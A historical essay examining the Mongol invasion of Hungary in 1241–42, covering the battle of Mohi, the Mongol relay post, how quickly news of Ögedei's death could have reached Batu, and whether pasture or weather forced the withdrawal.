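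Many nobles also disliked Béla. He had taken back estates that earlier kings had given away, made the nobles submit their requests in writing, and burned the chairs in which barons used to sit in the king's presence. Roger describes both sides of this quarrel at length because he thinks it was the main reason Hungary fell so fast. He says some nobles wanted Béla to lose a battle so that he would value them more.

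The Cumans made the quarrel worse. Kotian, the Cuman leader who had brought the Rus princes into the war of 1223, had fled to Hungary with his people, and Béla had sponsored his baptism. The king wanted soldiers who depended on him rather than on the barons. The Hungarians complained that the newcomers harmed them and that the lowliest Cuman could see the king when they could not. The Cumans resented Béla's attempt to spread them across the country. During Lent, which began on 13 February, he put Kotian and his family under guard because people suspected them of working for the Mongols.

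When Denis's messenger asked for help in March, Béla had no armed force with him. Denis arrived on the fourth day after the messenger. The king sent the barons and bishops home to fetch their men only after Denis arrived. He also summoned the Cumans and asked the duke of Austria for help. He collected troops from Esztergom and Székesfehérvár, each a day away, crossed the Danube to Pest, and waited.

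King Béla forbade his men to fight the raiders, which was sensible while the army was still gathering but made him look timid. Archbishop Ugrin disobeyed and chased some Mongols into a marsh. His armoured men got stuck, the Mongols shot them, and Ugrin escaped with three or four companions. The duke of Austria arrived with very few men, won a skirmish, and went home. The Hungarians praised the duke and blamed the king.

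Around this time a crowd broke into the house where Kotian was staying, killed him and his companions, and threw their heads out of the windows. Some blamed the duke and some the king. Roger does not decide between them, but he is sure that Kotian was innocent. The Cumans who were coming to join the army heard the news, and peasants began attacking them. They fought back, destroyed a party of nobles on its way to the muster, and left for Bulgaria, burning villages as they went. Béla thus lost the only large force in his kingdom that had fought the Mongols before.

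King Béla left Pest in early April, about three weeks after calling out the army. The Mongols retreated ahead of him to the river Sajó, about 90 miles (145 km) to the east. If the march took a week, as some accounts say, he covered 13 miles (21 km) a day, although Roger calls the advance slow.

### Were Legnica and Mohi timed together?

The Mongols had a general plan. They attacked Poland, the Verecke pass and Transylvania within a few weeks of one another. In 1237 they had also placed four armies around the Rus principalities and waited for the rivers to freeze, as Julian reported at the time. After Legnica, Orda and Baidar moved only briefly towards Bohemia. They then hurried through Moravia without besieging its fortified towns and joined the other Mongol forces in Hungary, their main target from the start.

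The plan may have had as much to do with relations among the princes as with the enemy. Pow notes that all four branches of the family of Chinggis had members in the invasion and that some of them were on bad terms. Separate routes kept them apart and may also have been a way to divide the profits. Qadan and Büri's route, for example, led to the silver mines, and Böchek's led to the salt-producing districts.

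The campaign did not require two battles in the same week. The columns could have exchanged some messages in March, when the Polish column was at Kraków, about 170 miles (270 km) from the Verecke pass. A rider covering 50 miles (80 km) a day could have made the trip in three or four days if he got through the mountains safely, so a question and its answer would have taken about a week. By 9 April the armies were some 300 miles (480 km) apart. At the same speed, news of Legnica would have reached the Sajó around 15 April. To arrive before the battle at Mohi, a messenger would have had to average about 200 miles (320 km) a day across country that the Mongols did not control.

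The generals could in theory have fixed the dates of the battles in advance, but they could not make their enemies appear on those dates. Duke Henry of Silesia chose to fight at Legnica. King Wenceslas of Bohemia was bringing him more troops, which gave the Mongols a good local reason to attack before Wenceslas arrived. Béla decided when to leave Pest. Victory at Legnica was also uncertain. According to a Polish friar, the Mongols admitted a few years later that they had been about to flee when the Polish line collapsed.

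Batu also did not need a victory in Silesia that week, because the Mongol column in Poland had already kept Henry busy at home. Even if Henry had beaten Orda and Baidar on 9 April, he would have needed about three weeks to reach the Sajó at 15 miles a day.

Some historians believe that Batu meant to wait for the other columns before fighting Béla, but if so, the timing failed. One force took Sibiu, 215 miles (345 km) from Mohi, on the day of the battle. Nine days earlier, Qadan and Büri were at Bistrița, 175 miles (280 km) from Mohi, and they would have had to march nearly 20 miles (32 km) a day to arrive in time. Pow doubts that either force was at the battle.

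### The battle of Mohi

The armies camped on opposite sides of the Sajó with a bridge between them. Béla's men set up a crowded camp surrounded by wagons. Roger writes that a thousand of them stood guard each night, but that nobody thought the enemy could cross the wide, muddy river except by the bridge.

The Mongols planned to cross in three places. Batu would attack at the bridge, Shiban would use a ford upstream, and Subutai would build another bridge downstream and come up behind the camp. Thomas of Split writes that a Rus captive escaped from the Mongols and warned the Hungarians. On the night of 10 April, Ugrin and the king's brother, Coloman, hurried to the bridge, caught the first Mongols while they were still crossing, and drove them back with heavy losses. They left a guard there and returned to camp, thinking they had won.

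Around dawn the Mongols used seven stone-throwing machines to clear the bridge, and Shiban's men came down from the ford. Batu crossed and began fighting before Subutai had finished his own bridge, so for some time Batu faced the Hungarians with only part of his army and the river behind him. He lost thirty of his guards and an officer named Bakatu.

If the whole Hungarian army had come out at once, it might have pushed Batu into the river. But the king had not ordered his men to get ready, and Ugrin publicly criticized him for it. By the time a larger force advanced, more Mongols had crossed. Subutai finally appeared from the south, and the Hungarians withdrew into their camp before he could cut them off.

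Batu wanted to retreat, but Subutai said he would not turn back before reaching the Danube. Batu later blamed Subutai for the losses, and Subutai replied that Batu had attacked without knowing that the second bridge was unfinished. Although their forces were on the same battlefield, Batu did not know how far Subutai had got. The story of Subutai's courage comes from his own biography, so his family may have exaggerated it, but they had less reason to invent the delay in finishing the bridge.

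Inside the camp, soldiers could not find their commanders, and arrows kept them from forming a line. Coloman led one more attack, but the men he thought were coming to help him were leaving. The Mongols had left a gap in their ring and did not shoot at anyone who used it. More and more Hungarians escaped that way, and the Mongols hunted them along the road to Pest. Roger says bodies covered the ground for two days' journey. Béla and Coloman got away, but Coloman later died of his wounds.

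The size of both armies is uncertain. Roger gives the Mongols 500,000 men, while his editors cite estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 for the invasion as a whole. Rashid al-Din gives 40,000. Modern estimates for Mohi range from about 15,000 to 70,000 Mongols and from 10,000 to 80,000 Hungarians, so depending on which figures are combined, either side could have greatly outnumbered the other. At Legnica each side may have had fewer than 10,000.

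Béla did not have all his troops at Mohi. The bishop of Oradea had gathered men to join him, but chased a band of Mongols and fled when they brought up spare horses with dummies in the saddles. Count Ladislas of Somogy was still on his way with his troops when he met people fleeing the battlefield. Laszlovszky, Pow and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42*, use such cases to argue that Hungary kept a good part of its forces, especially in the west. Those troops helped hold the Danube until it froze the following winter. The Mongols had come near the river in three days, but then took about ten months to cross it.

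## How the relay post worked and what it cost

A Mongol messenger could get fresh horses through the yam, the relay post, in territory the Mongols already governed, but he could not count on finding any in Poland or Hungary in 1241. The yam carried envoys, tribute and wagonloads of food as well as letters, mostly at the expense of the people who lived along the roads.

### What happened at a station

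A traveller first had to prove his right to use the station, usually with a paiza, a tablet of wood, iron, silver or gold that might have a tiger or a gyrfalcon on it. Vér (2016), in *The postal system of the Mongol Empire in northeastern Turkestan*, cites a classification in which only some tablets gave access to the yam, while others showed that the holder had an official or military position or allowed him to go about at night. Khubilai's government also issued sealed written permits that stated how many horses the bearer could take, from one to five.

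The station keeper then fed and lodged him. The daily ration was about 1.3 lb (600 g) of meat, the same weight of grain and 1.8 US pints (0.84 litres) of alcohol, plus rice in China. Officials sent local people written orders for horses, and some of these orders survive from the Turfan region, in what is now Xinjiang. In one, an official asks for a horse for three days for an envoy named Töngül. Vér argues from the wording that the horse carried fodder, though an earlier scholar thought it was meant as food for the envoy.

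The traveller left his tired horse at the station and took a fresh one. An attendant often rode with him, presumably to bring that horse back from the next station. Carpini, whom Batu had told to hurry, changed horses five or six times a day, and Rubruck two or three times.

### Envoys, express couriers and runners

An envoy went in person because he had to negotiate or give orders. He usually brought companions, so he needed several horses at each station.

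Express couriers carried little and rode through the night. Zheng Sixiao, a Chinese writer who stayed loyal to the fallen Song dynasty, described "falcon envoys" who changed horses at every station and passed eight or nine stations in 24 hours. These men seem to have ridden the whole way themselves, whereas express riders in Iran around 1300 worked in relays.

In China, runners carried documents too. *The Postal Relay System in Western Asia under the Mongol Rule* (Kim 2022) traces them to a service that the Jin dynasty started in 1206. Jin runners wore belts with bells and could ride only if the message was about mobilising troops or preventing floods. Khubilai set up his own express post in 1261, and Erdenekhishig (2026) describes it as an addition to the horse relay, which continued. The *Yuan Shi* puts the runners' posts 10, 15 or 25 *li* apart, roughly 3 to 8 miles (5–12.5 km). Marco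 Polo, who also mentions the bells, says three miles (5 km). A runner could cover three miles in about half an hour and hand over to a fresh man.

### From Chinggis to Khubilai

Chinggis Khan already had a simple version of the yam. The Daoist monk Changchun used post stations when he crossed Central Asia to meet the khan in the early 1220s, and in 1227 one of Chinggis's advisers rode post horses to the former Jin capital.

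The *Yuan Shi* dates the first stations to 1229, when a kurultai proclaimed Ögedei khan. In the *Secret History*, Ögedei orders a station for every stage of the road, each with twenty horses and twenty keepers, and forbids messengers to wander among the people unless their business is urgent. That rule would make little sense unless messengers were already a nuisance, so Ögedei was probably reforming an existing post. Chaghadai linked his own stations to Ögedei's and built more towards Batu's lands, creating an east-west route across the steppe. The governor Körgüz brought the relay post to north-eastern Iran around 1240.

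By then the relay post had several kinds of road. Chinese records list 119 stations in the north, of which 57 were for wagons, 38 for riders on horseback, and 24 for a restricted route for urgent business. The wagons supplied Qaraqorum, which could not feed itself.

The network was densest in Khubilai's China. The table compares the distances and horse numbers that different sources give.

| Place | Miles (km) between stations | Horses per station | Source |
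|---|---|---|---|
| Ögedei's lands | One stage | 20 | *Secret History* |
| Mongolia to northern China | 19 (30) | Not given | Rashid al-Din |
| China, settled country | 25–30 (40–48) | 20, from his totals | Marco Polo |
| China, empty country | 35–40 (56–64) | 20, from his totals | Marco Polo |
| China | 28 (45) | Not given | Zheng Sixiao |
| China, late in Khubilai's reign | Not given | About 36 on average | Vér |
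| Iran, around 1300 | 11 (18) | 15 | Rashid al-Din |

Polo's distances agree well with Zheng's, but his totals of 10,000 stations and 200,000 horses are much too high. Vér cites more than 1,400 stations and about 50,000 horses for Khubilai's Chinese territories, along with nearly 6,000 boats, 4,000 carts and over 200 dogs. An official compilation of 1330–31 lists about 1,350 stations, and other sources name 600 more, but even the combined total is only about a fifth of Polo's.

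Polo may have included the runners' posts in his count, since they stood so close together that there could have been several thousand of them. That would not explain his figure for horses, but he may have heard how many horses people owed, which was more than the stations held. China had about 750,000 postal households, families the government registered to support the yam. A rule of 1264 required every four of them to provide a horse, which would make about 187,000. But many must have provided boats, carts or oxen instead, so the match with Polo's figure may be a coincidence.

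Scholars disagree about where the Mongols got the idea for their relay post. China had run government relays for centuries, and the historian David Morgan thinks the Mongol system most resembled that of the Khitans, who ruled Mongolia and part of northern China before the Jin. Vér makes a case for Central Asia. Chinese sources mention 66 or 68 stations on the road to the Uyghurs in 647, and two Uyghur orders for horses survive from before the Mongol conquest. Vér thinks the Mongols combined existing systems and adapted them. Morgan also points out that anyone running a large empire is likely to think of couriers, so the Mongols may not have needed much help with the basic idea.

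### Stations on campaign

Armies extended the yam as they advanced. *Postal organisation (yam) in the Golden Horde* cites the view that Chinggis marched against Khwarazm along a special post road, which Changchun and Jin envoys then used.

Setting up such a line would have taken a small share of an army's horses but a much larger share of its men. At Ögedei's standard of twenty horses and twenty keepers per station, with stations 19 miles (30 km) apart, a line of 1,000 miles (1,600 km) would need 53 stations. Those stations would take about 1,060 horses, or 2% of a full tümen's 50,000, and 1,060 men, more than a tenth of its soldiers. The Mongols therefore had good reason to make conquered people do the work, and setting up stations became one of their standard demands on new subjects.

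The post carried orders out and brought reports, envoys and tribute back. After crossing the Oxus in 1256, Hülegü sent express messengers to order local rulers to provide troops and weapons. Juvaini says the Mongols built stations to find out what their enemies were doing and to move goods between east and west. In 1281 Khubilai had 30 stations built between Shanxi in northern China and Beshbalik in Central Asia, and more beyond, to gather intelligence about rebellious princes.

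Historians know much less about how quickly the Mongols set up stations behind a moving army, or how long those stations lasted. Many probably became permanent once the Mongols had a governor and a tax system there. Elsewhere the line of stations may have had gaps, as Pow suspects it did on the steppe behind Batu's army in 1241–42.

### Who paid for it

Postal households made up about 6% of China's population. Under a decree of 1238, every four postal households on the older census had to provide one horse, compared with one for every 134 ordinary households. In return, postal households paid less tax, but this didn't cover their costs, and in about 1281 the government began paying for travellers' food. Local officials embezzled most of the money and made the households cover the shortfall.

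In Iran, Möngke approved a new tax in 1251 that was supposed to pay for the stations and stop envoys from taking what they wanted. It ranged from one to ten dinars, depending on wealth. Hülegü's campaign soon cost more than the tax raised, and in 1258 the top rate went up to 500 dinars. Kim found no evidence of whether the rate came down after the war. According to Rashid al-Din, governors later used visiting envoys as an excuse to collect the tax ten times a year, and in some places twenty or thirty.

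Merchants also added to the cost of the yam. Many were business partners of Mongol nobles, who let them use it for private trade. Möngke took away the merchants' paizas, reserved the stations for princes and high officials on government business, and told travellers to keep out of towns and villages where they had no official business. Khubilai issued similar restrictions in 1263 and 1272, so Möngke's evidently did not last.

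### How overuse delayed urgent messages

By the 1290s the yam in Iran had far more users than it could serve. Royal wives, princes, army officers, falconers, leopard keepers and grooms all sent their own envoys. People even used envoys in lawsuits over inheritances. Rashid al-Din complains that envoys outnumbered all other travellers, and that 5,000 horses at every station would not have been enough.

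Envoys competed for horses and food, so they brought armed escorts, usually of two or three hundred men even on minor errands. The escorts needed horses too, which made the shortage worse. An envoy with 250 men would have needed the horses of more than twelve stations of the size Ögedei had ordered. Some governors gave supplies to whichever party paid them most. Thieves stole paizas, posed as envoys and robbed the stations. As a result, Kim writes, envoys on important business often could not get what they needed and had to make several trips to finish one mission.

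A few missing horses could slow a message greatly. Suppose stations are 11 miles (18 km) apart and an express courier with fresh horses covers 224 miles (360 km) in 24 hours, as Rashid al-Din says Ghazan's did. Each stage takes about 1.2 hours. If a station has no horses, the courier must continue on his tired one at a walk, and the next stage takes about 2.8 hours. If every third station has no horses, he covers only about 155 miles (250 km) a day.

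### Ghazan's reforms

Ghazan, who ruled Iran from 1295 to 1304, dealt with the problem mainly by barring most people from using the yam. He told the stations to refuse horses to anyone without a letter bearing his signature or gold seal, and he locked the seals in a box that nobody could open without his permission. He cancelled the old paizas and gave officials new ones that bore their names and that they had to return when they left office. Ordinary envoys got money for food but could no longer use post horses.

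These rules could have stopped a frontier commander from reporting an attack in time. Ghazan therefore gave commanders permits he had already sealed, each good for one to four horses. Senior commanders also received five tablets for express messengers, and middle-ranking commanders received three.

Ghazan kept fifteen well-fed horses and two runners at each station on the main roads, for urgent business only. Vassaf, a Persian tax official and historian, puts the stations 15 miles (24 km) apart instead of 11. He also says that each letter had a note of when and where the courier had set out, and that the next station marked it with one sign if the courier was on time and another if he was more than an hour late.

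The reforms also took tax collection away from the governors. Ghazan's officials drew up a central tax register, and each village displayed a plaque listing what it owed, so governors could no longer invent a new charge whenever an envoy appeared.

The historian Adam Silverstein thinks these changes brought the yam closer to older Near Eastern posts, and that Ghazan borrowed his couriers from the Mamluks. Kim argues that Ghazan followed Khubilai's China, which already had runners, government money for food, and permits that limited the number of horses. Kim's case is stronger because he can show how the knowledge may have reached Iran, through Bolad, a former minister of Khubilai's who had settled there and worked with Rashid al-Din.

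Rashid al-Din is also the main source for the disorder before the reforms. According to Vassaf, he was responsible for the post stations himself, so he may well have exaggerated both the abuses and the success of the reforms. But Möngke's restrictions and the tax rise of 1258 show that the yam was overloaded and expensive long before Rashid al-Din took charge of it.

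## How fast news crossed the empire

Marco Polo claimed that an express courier in Khubilai's China could cover 250 miles (400 km) in a day, or 300 (480 km) if he kept going through the night. Other versions of his book differ, and Yule and Cordier's edition of *The Travels of Marco Polo* has 200 to 250 miles by day "and as much in the night". At that rate couriers would have to average 17 to 21 mph (27–34 km/h) around the clock, yet in the same passage they slow down after dark so that men carrying torches on foot can keep up.

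Polo's lower figures are believable for a relay on a good road. Zheng Sixiao's figure of eight or nine stations in 24 hours, at 28 miles (45 km) each, comes to 224–252 miles (360–405 km). Rashid al-Din's figure for Ghazan's couriers in Iran is also 224 miles, although he may have been praising his own department. An archbishop in Iran, whom Pow cites, wrote in 1330 that couriers in China could cover a three-month journey in fifteen days. If ordinary travellers made 25 miles (40 km) a day, the couriers made 150 miles (240 km) a day.

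Long relays elsewhere were slower. Yule mentions in his notes a nineteenth-century Turkish post that took 20 days to cover the 1,100 miles (1,770 km) from Constantinople to Baghdad. Four men each rode one leg, day and night, and averaged 55 miles (89 km) a day.

All these couriers had established roads, and the ones Polo described also had a large population to supply their horses. Conditions were very different on the steppe between Mongolia and Europe, where the best-studied message may have arrived too late.

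### News of Ögedei's death

Ögedei died in Mongolia on 11 December 1241. According to Thomas of Split, the Mongols had left Dalmatia, on the Adriatic coast, by the end of March 1242. A messenger therefore had at most 110 days to reach Batu, even if he set out as soon as Ögedei died and Batu left as soon as he heard.

For most of the twentieth century, Western historians believed the Mongols left Europe because of this news. Carpini reported that the army in Hungary retreated because someone had poisoned the emperor. C. de Bridia, a Franciscan who wrote another account of Carpini's mission, says outright that Batu left when he heard of the death. Before considering motives, Pow asks whether a messenger could have reached Hungary in time.

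The straight-line distance from Qaraqorum to Esztergom, on the Danube, is about 3,700 miles (6,000 km). The route through the Syr Darya, the Volga and Kiev, roughly the one Carpini took, is about 4,100 miles (6,600 km), measured in straight lines between those places. A messenger would have had to average 37 miles (60 km) a day to cover that route in 110 days, or 47 miles (75 km) a day if bends in the road added a quarter to the distance.

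The table compares the 37 miles with other journeys. Most of the dates come from Pow and from the friars' reports, published in English in *Mission to Asia* (Dawson, 1966). The speeds are again based on straight lines between the main places, so people actually rode faster than the table shows.

| Traveller or source | Journey | Days | Miles (km) a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger to Batu | Qaraqorum to the Danube, December 1241 – March 1242 | 110 at most | 37 (60) needed |
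| Carpini, outward | Volga to Mongolia, April–July 1246 | 105 | 27 (43) |
| Carpini, return | Mongolia to the Volga, November 1246 – May 1247 | 173 | 16 (26) |
| Rubruck, outward | Volga to Qaraqorum, from September 1253 | 112 | 25 (40) |
| Rubruck, return | Möngke's court to Batu's, summer 1254 | 70 | 36 (58) |
| King Het'um of Lesser Armenia | Volga to Möngke's court, May–September 1254 | 123 | 23 (37) |
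| Chang De, Möngke's envoy to Hülegü | Qaraqorum to the Syr Darya, February–March 1259 | 44 | 39 (62) |
| Al-Umari, Syrian historian, 14th century | Syr Darya to the Danube | About 120 | 20 (32) |
| *Yuan Shi* | Beijing to the lands of Jochi's family | Over 200 | Under 18 (29) |

Pow estimates the length of the whole journey in two ways. Chang De's 44 days to the Syr Darya plus al-Umari's figure of four months from there to the Danube gives about 164 days. Rubruck's ride from the Volga to Mongolia plus his estimate for the steppe farther west gives about 174 days. By these estimates, the news would have reached the Danube between 24 May and 3 June 1242, about two months after the Mongols had left.

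Both totals are probably too high for a messenger. Pow grants that al-Umari's informants were probably merchants carrying goods. Rubruck spent 12 days of his journey waiting in one town for Batu's scribe. Rubruck had entered the steppe from the Crimea, so his figure of two months' fast riding from the Danube to the Don did not come from experience.

The *Yuan Shi* figure is the least reliable. It refers to urgent riding on relay horses, but the compilers gave it to explain why they knew so little about Jochi's lands, so they had a reason to stress the distance. Vassaf puts Beijing 40 days from Qaraqorum. Adding Carpini's 105 days gives about 145 days for the same journey, and an urgent courier would probably have been faster than Carpini, who was an elderly friar.

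### Could a relay have done it?

Carpini, Rubruck and Chang De each rode the whole way. A relay as fast as the Turkish post to Baghdad would have covered 4,100 miles in about 75 days.

Pow compares the messengers with Charles XII of Sweden, who in 1714 rode from the Ottoman frontier to Stralsund on the Baltic. He covered about 1,035 miles (1,666 km) in 16 days, or 65 miles (104 km) a day, and his legs swelled so badly that someone had to cut off his boots. Pow doubts that a messenger could have kept up that pace for months. A single rider probably could not have, but in a relay fresh riders would have taken over.

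C. de Bridia appears to describe a much faster journey, saying that Carpini's party often rode more than thirty Bohemian miles (about 130 miles, or 210 km) in a day. The editor George Painter thought a copyist had written "xxx" for "xx" or "xv", but a second manuscript, from 1339, has the same number. Pow argues that at such a speed the party would not have needed over five months to reach Mongolia. He suggests that Carpini's companions may have meant Roman miles, thirty of which are about 28 miles (44 km), very close to the party's average from the Volga.

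Rubruck also overestimated his speed. He thought he covered the distance from Paris to Orléans almost every day on the steppe east of the Volga. Dawson's notes put Paris to Orléans at over 75 miles (120 km) and this whole stretch of Rubruck's journey at a little over 1,000 miles (1,600 km). He took about 46 days to cross it, so he averaged 22 miles (35 km) a day or slightly more.

Chang De's journey is the best evidence that the news could have arrived in time, although Pow cites it as evidence that it could not. Even in February and March, Chang De averaged 39 miles (62 km) a day, slightly more than the messenger of 1241 needed. If that messenger had matched his pace as far as the Syr Darya, he would have had 66 days left to cover the remaining 2,400 miles (3,900 km), or 36 miles (59 km) a day. Rubruck, a heavy man who was not a courier, travelled that fast on his way home.

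But Rubruck was travelling in summer, by a northern route that Pow thinks nobody could have used in winter. It had no towns, and the only grass for the horses grew along the rivers. Even in summer his party ran out of food and nearly exhausted its mounts. Carpini's outward journey took 105 days, and his return in winter took 173. Urgency may explain some of that difference, because his guides on the way out had orders to get him to Güyük's enthronement in time. Chang De reported that people near his route travelled between stations on sledges drawn by dogs or horses, so winter was less of an obstacle where there were stations.

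There were fewer stations west of the Syr Darya. If Chaghadai's stations and Batu's were linked at all when Ögedei died, the link was recent. Twelve years later, Rubruck could still ride for two or three days east of the Volga without meeting anyone, and his horses often tired before he found fresh ones. Carpini often slept on the snow on his way back. According to C. de Bridia, armies on campaign left troops behind to run temporary stations, so a messenger would have found some help in 1242. But Carpini's ride from the Dnieper to the Volga in February and March 1246 suggests that this help was limited. His Mongol guides had orders to hurry and he changed horses three or four times on most days, yet he averaged at most 20 miles (32 km) a day, little more than half the speed the messenger needed.

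Pow also doubts that anyone at court would have sent the news at once. Two of Ögedei's widows, Möge and Töregene, competed for power after his death. Töregene, who won, wanted the throne for her son Güyük. Batu was Güyük's enemy and had a large army, so Töregene had good reason to make arrangements before telling him. Juvaini says she sent messengers to the princes but doesn't say when.

The Mongols sometimes stopped all travel when a ruler died. *The Hülegüids, 1258-1335, and the challenge of extended lines of communication* (Bateman, 2015) cites Rashid al-Din's report that after Güyük's death everyone had to stop where they were, even in the desert. The same happened when Hülegü died. The aim was to keep rivals from moving until the succession was clear. There is no record of such an order in 1241, and official messengers may have been exempt. But if the court waited two weeks and Batu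 took a week to decide, the messenger had only 89 days and needed to average 46 miles (74 km) a day.

A well-organised relay could have made the journey in the time available, so Pow overstates the case when he calls that time impossibly short. But the relay would have had to start at once and find fresh horses across the western steppe in winter, and Batu would have had to decide immediately. Pow found no record of anyone crossing by the northern route in under four months. He accepts that travel times alone cannot prove that the message came too late.

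### Whether Batu knew

Rashid al-Din writes that news of the khan's death had not reached Batu's army when it turned back from Hungary. Pow gives this passage a lot of weight because it seems to come from a Mongolian original. In the two Franciscan accounts, the news had arrived, but both accounts come from the same mission and so amount to one source.

Pow thinks the Franciscans may have confused Batu's retreat with Güyük's. According to the *Yuan Shi*, Ögedei ordered Güyük home from the western campaign at the end of 1240. A thirteenth-century Rus chronicle wrongly attributes Güyük's departure to Ögedei's death, which came a year later. Carpini relied heavily on Rus informants and gathered much of his information around Güyük's enthronement in 1246, when people could easily have confused the two departures. A modern English translation of a later Rus chronicle has added to the confusion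 by replacing Güyük's name with Batu's.

The historian Stephen Haw still thinks the succession made Batu leave. Sinor had objected that Batu never returned to Mongolia to help choose a new khan. Haw answers that Batu wanted to prevent Güyük's election, and that by staying in his own lands he could delay the decision and still influence events. Pow replies that Batu's army wandered home through the Balkans and did not reach the Volga until the end of 1243. He also points out that other Mongol armies kept fighting after Ögedei died, attacking the Song in 1242 and 1245 and defeating the Seljuks of Anatolia in 1243.

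Neither of these replies weakens Haw's argument much. A prince who wanted to delay an election had no reason to hurry, and Batu could have had his own reasons to stop even if no custom required it. The timing is a harder problem for Haw, since Batu could not have reacted to a death he had not heard about. But news that Ögedei was seriously ill could have been sent earlier, and Pow thinks Batu may have known about the khan's health. Historians have also proposed explanations that don't depend on a message, such as a shortage of pasture or the strength of Hungary's castles.

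### News of Möngke's death, 1259

Möngke died on 11 August 1259 while besieging a Song fortress in Sichuan. Khubilai was leading another army towards the middle Yangtze, about 480 miles (770 km) to the east. Their half-brother Möge sent him the news, which arrived on about 19 September, 39 days after Möngke's death. That is 12 miles (20 km) a day in a straight line. Song territory lay in between, so the messenger probably had to detour north, but even if that doubled the distance, he averaged only 25 miles (40 km) a day.

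After he heard the news, Khubilai kept advancing, crossed the Yangtze and besieged the city of Ezhou. He left for the north only after his wife Chabi warned him that his brother and rival, Ariq Böke, was raising troops.

Hülegü was about 3,900 miles (6,300 km) from Sichuan. He set out for Syria in September 1259, a month after Möngke's death, and took Aleppo in January 1260, apparently without knowing that Möngke, who had sent him west, was dead. The date he found out is uncertain. If it was the end of March, the news took 233 days and averaged 17 miles (27 km) a day, less than half the speed the messenger of 1241 needed. The news probably travelled by way of Mongolia, and people at court may have held it back, but the relay post was much better developed than it had been in 1241.

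Hülegü then withdrew most of his army from Syria. Haw sees a parallel with Batu's retreat. Pow points out that Hülegü, in a 1262 letter to Louis IX, described the move as his usual seasonal return to his pastures. Whatever his reason, he did not go back to Mongolia either.

### What the delays meant for command

Suppose Batu had reported his victory at Mohi to Ögedei on the day of the battle, 11 April 1241, and asked what to do next. If the messengers had averaged 37 miles a day each way and Ögedei had replied at once, the answer would have arrived in mid-November. By then Batu had held the country east of the Danube for seven months and was waiting for the river to freeze. At the pace of Pow's 164-day estimate, it would have arrived in early March 1242, just before the Mongols left.

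The court could therefore start a campaign and prepare for it in advance, as Möngke did when he reserved pasture and had bridges built for Hülegü. It could also recall a commander, but only slowly. Early in 1240 Güyük sent messengers from the west to announce that the war was won, although some peoples had not yet submitted. The decree ordering him home came at the end of the year. Batu carried on without him and invaded Poland and Hungary a few months later.

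Ögedei could not have directed the fighting in Hungary or told Batu when to cross the Danube, because his orders would have responded to conditions many months old. Batu had to make those decisions himself, as Jebe and Subutai had on the Dnieper in 1223. The court also had to rely on reports from commanders with their own interests, and it could not check those reports quickly. Güyük had quarrelled with Batu and may have announced victory so that he could go home.

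Bateman sees slow communication with China as a lasting political problem for Hülegü's successors in Iran. They owed their legitimacy partly to the Great Khan and in theory had to consult him and take his instructions. But they could hardly govern if they waited for his answers, so they were always tempted to act alone. Wars between the branches of the family also closed the roads. In 1305 Öljeitü told Philip IV of France that the roads were open again after some forty years of conflict. Even Rashid al-Din could not find out the names of all the wives of Temür, the reigning Great Khan, which he blamed on the distance and the closed roads.

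## Where pasture, climate and terrain slowed the Mongols

If news from Mongolia did not make Batu leave Hungary in March 1242, he probably left because of conditions in Hungary. Historians have blamed a shortage of grass, a wet spring, strong fortresses and the army's losses. Mongol armies met similar obstacles in Syria and southern Asia, where they could often outmarch their enemies but could not always stay.

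### Was there enough grass in Hungary?

Sinor argued in 1972 that the Great Hungarian Plain was too small to feed a large nomad army. He put its area at 38,600 square miles (100,000 km²), or about 24.7 million acres, and estimated that a horse needed 10 acres of grazing a month, or 120 a year. On these figures, the plain could support 205,920 horses, enough for 68,640 riders with three horses each. In 1999 he changed all these inputs and got a similar answer. The table also shows the result using the five to ten acres per horse that Stephen Haw thinks is enough.

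| Calculation | Grazing land, sq miles (km²) | Acres per horse per year | Horses | Horses per rider | Riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinor, 1972 | 38,600 (100,000) | 120 | 205,920 | 3 | 68,640 |
| Sinor, 1999 | 16,200 (42,000) | 25 | 415,136 | 5 | 83,027 |
| Haw's ten acres, whole plain | 38,600 (100,000) | 10 | 2.47 million | 3 | 824,000 |
| Haw's five acres, whole plain | 38,600 (100,000) | 5 | 4.94 million | 3 | 1.65 million |
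| Haw's ten acres, Sinor's smaller area | 16,200 (42,000) | 10 | 1.04 million | 5 | 208,000 |

Sinor took his figure of 120 acres per horse from American statistics on horse breeding, and it is far too high. Smith estimates that good steppe yields 534 lb of dry grass per acre (600 kg per hectare). At that yield, 120 acres would grow nearly twelve times what a Mongol pony eats in a year, and about ten acres would feed one.

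Pow, who quotes both calculations, suspects that Sinor adjusted the numbers to fit his conclusion. In the 1999 version, Sinor supposed an army of 100,000 men with at least 400,000 horses, but by his own figures the plain could feed 415,136. He found a shortage only by giving each man five horses instead of four.

The larger totals are also misleading because they count the whole plain as pasture. Much of it was marsh, woodland or ploughed land, and the villagers' animals needed grass too, although the Mongols killed or took many of them. A yearly average also overstates the winter supply. Grass stops growing in autumn, so by February the herds had only what was left standing under the snow.

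An army of 100,000 men with five horses each would need about 7,800 square miles (20,200 km²) of pasture at ten acres per horse. That is a fifth of the whole plain, but nearly half of the area that Sinor later counted as usable grazing. The Mongols probably had enough grass, but much less to spare than if the plain could have fed 2.5 million horses.

Livestock records from the eighteenth century support this. Pow notes that the town of Debrecen kept 13,500 cattle, 1,100 horses and 18,000 sheep on at most 77 square miles (200 km²) of pasture. Counting five sheep as one horse, that makes 18,200 large animals, while Sinor's figure of 120 acres per animal would have allowed only 412. Pow admits that land use and climate had changed since 1241. He gives no exact total, but he thinks the plain could support millions of animals.

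Sinor's only direct contemporary evidence for a pasture shortage in Hungary was a remark by Thomas of Split. Thomas wrote that Qadan brought only part of his army to Split in early March 1242 because the weather was still bitterly cold and there was not enough grass for all the horses. But Split is on a rugged coast, so his remark is weak evidence about the Hungarian plain. If pasture did run short in Hungary, Batu could have sent horses to Wallachia or the Black Sea steppe for a season and brought them back.

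The historian David Morgan doubted Sinor's figures but still found a shortage of pasture more convincing than the other explanations. Joseph Fletcher objected that the Mongols had campaigned in the rice fields of southern China and Vietnam, so a lack of grazing was unlikely to stop them. But they relied heavily on infantry and ships in the south, which weakens the comparison.

### The weather in early 1242

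Ulf Büntgen and Nicola Di Cosmo suggested in 2016 that one bad season mattered more than the size of the plain. Tree rings from the Romanian Carpathians and the Austrian Alps point to warm summers from 1238 to 1241, then a sharp cooling in 1242. Written sources describe the winter of 1241–42 as hard, with heavy snow and a frozen Danube, which the Mongols finally crossed in January or February.

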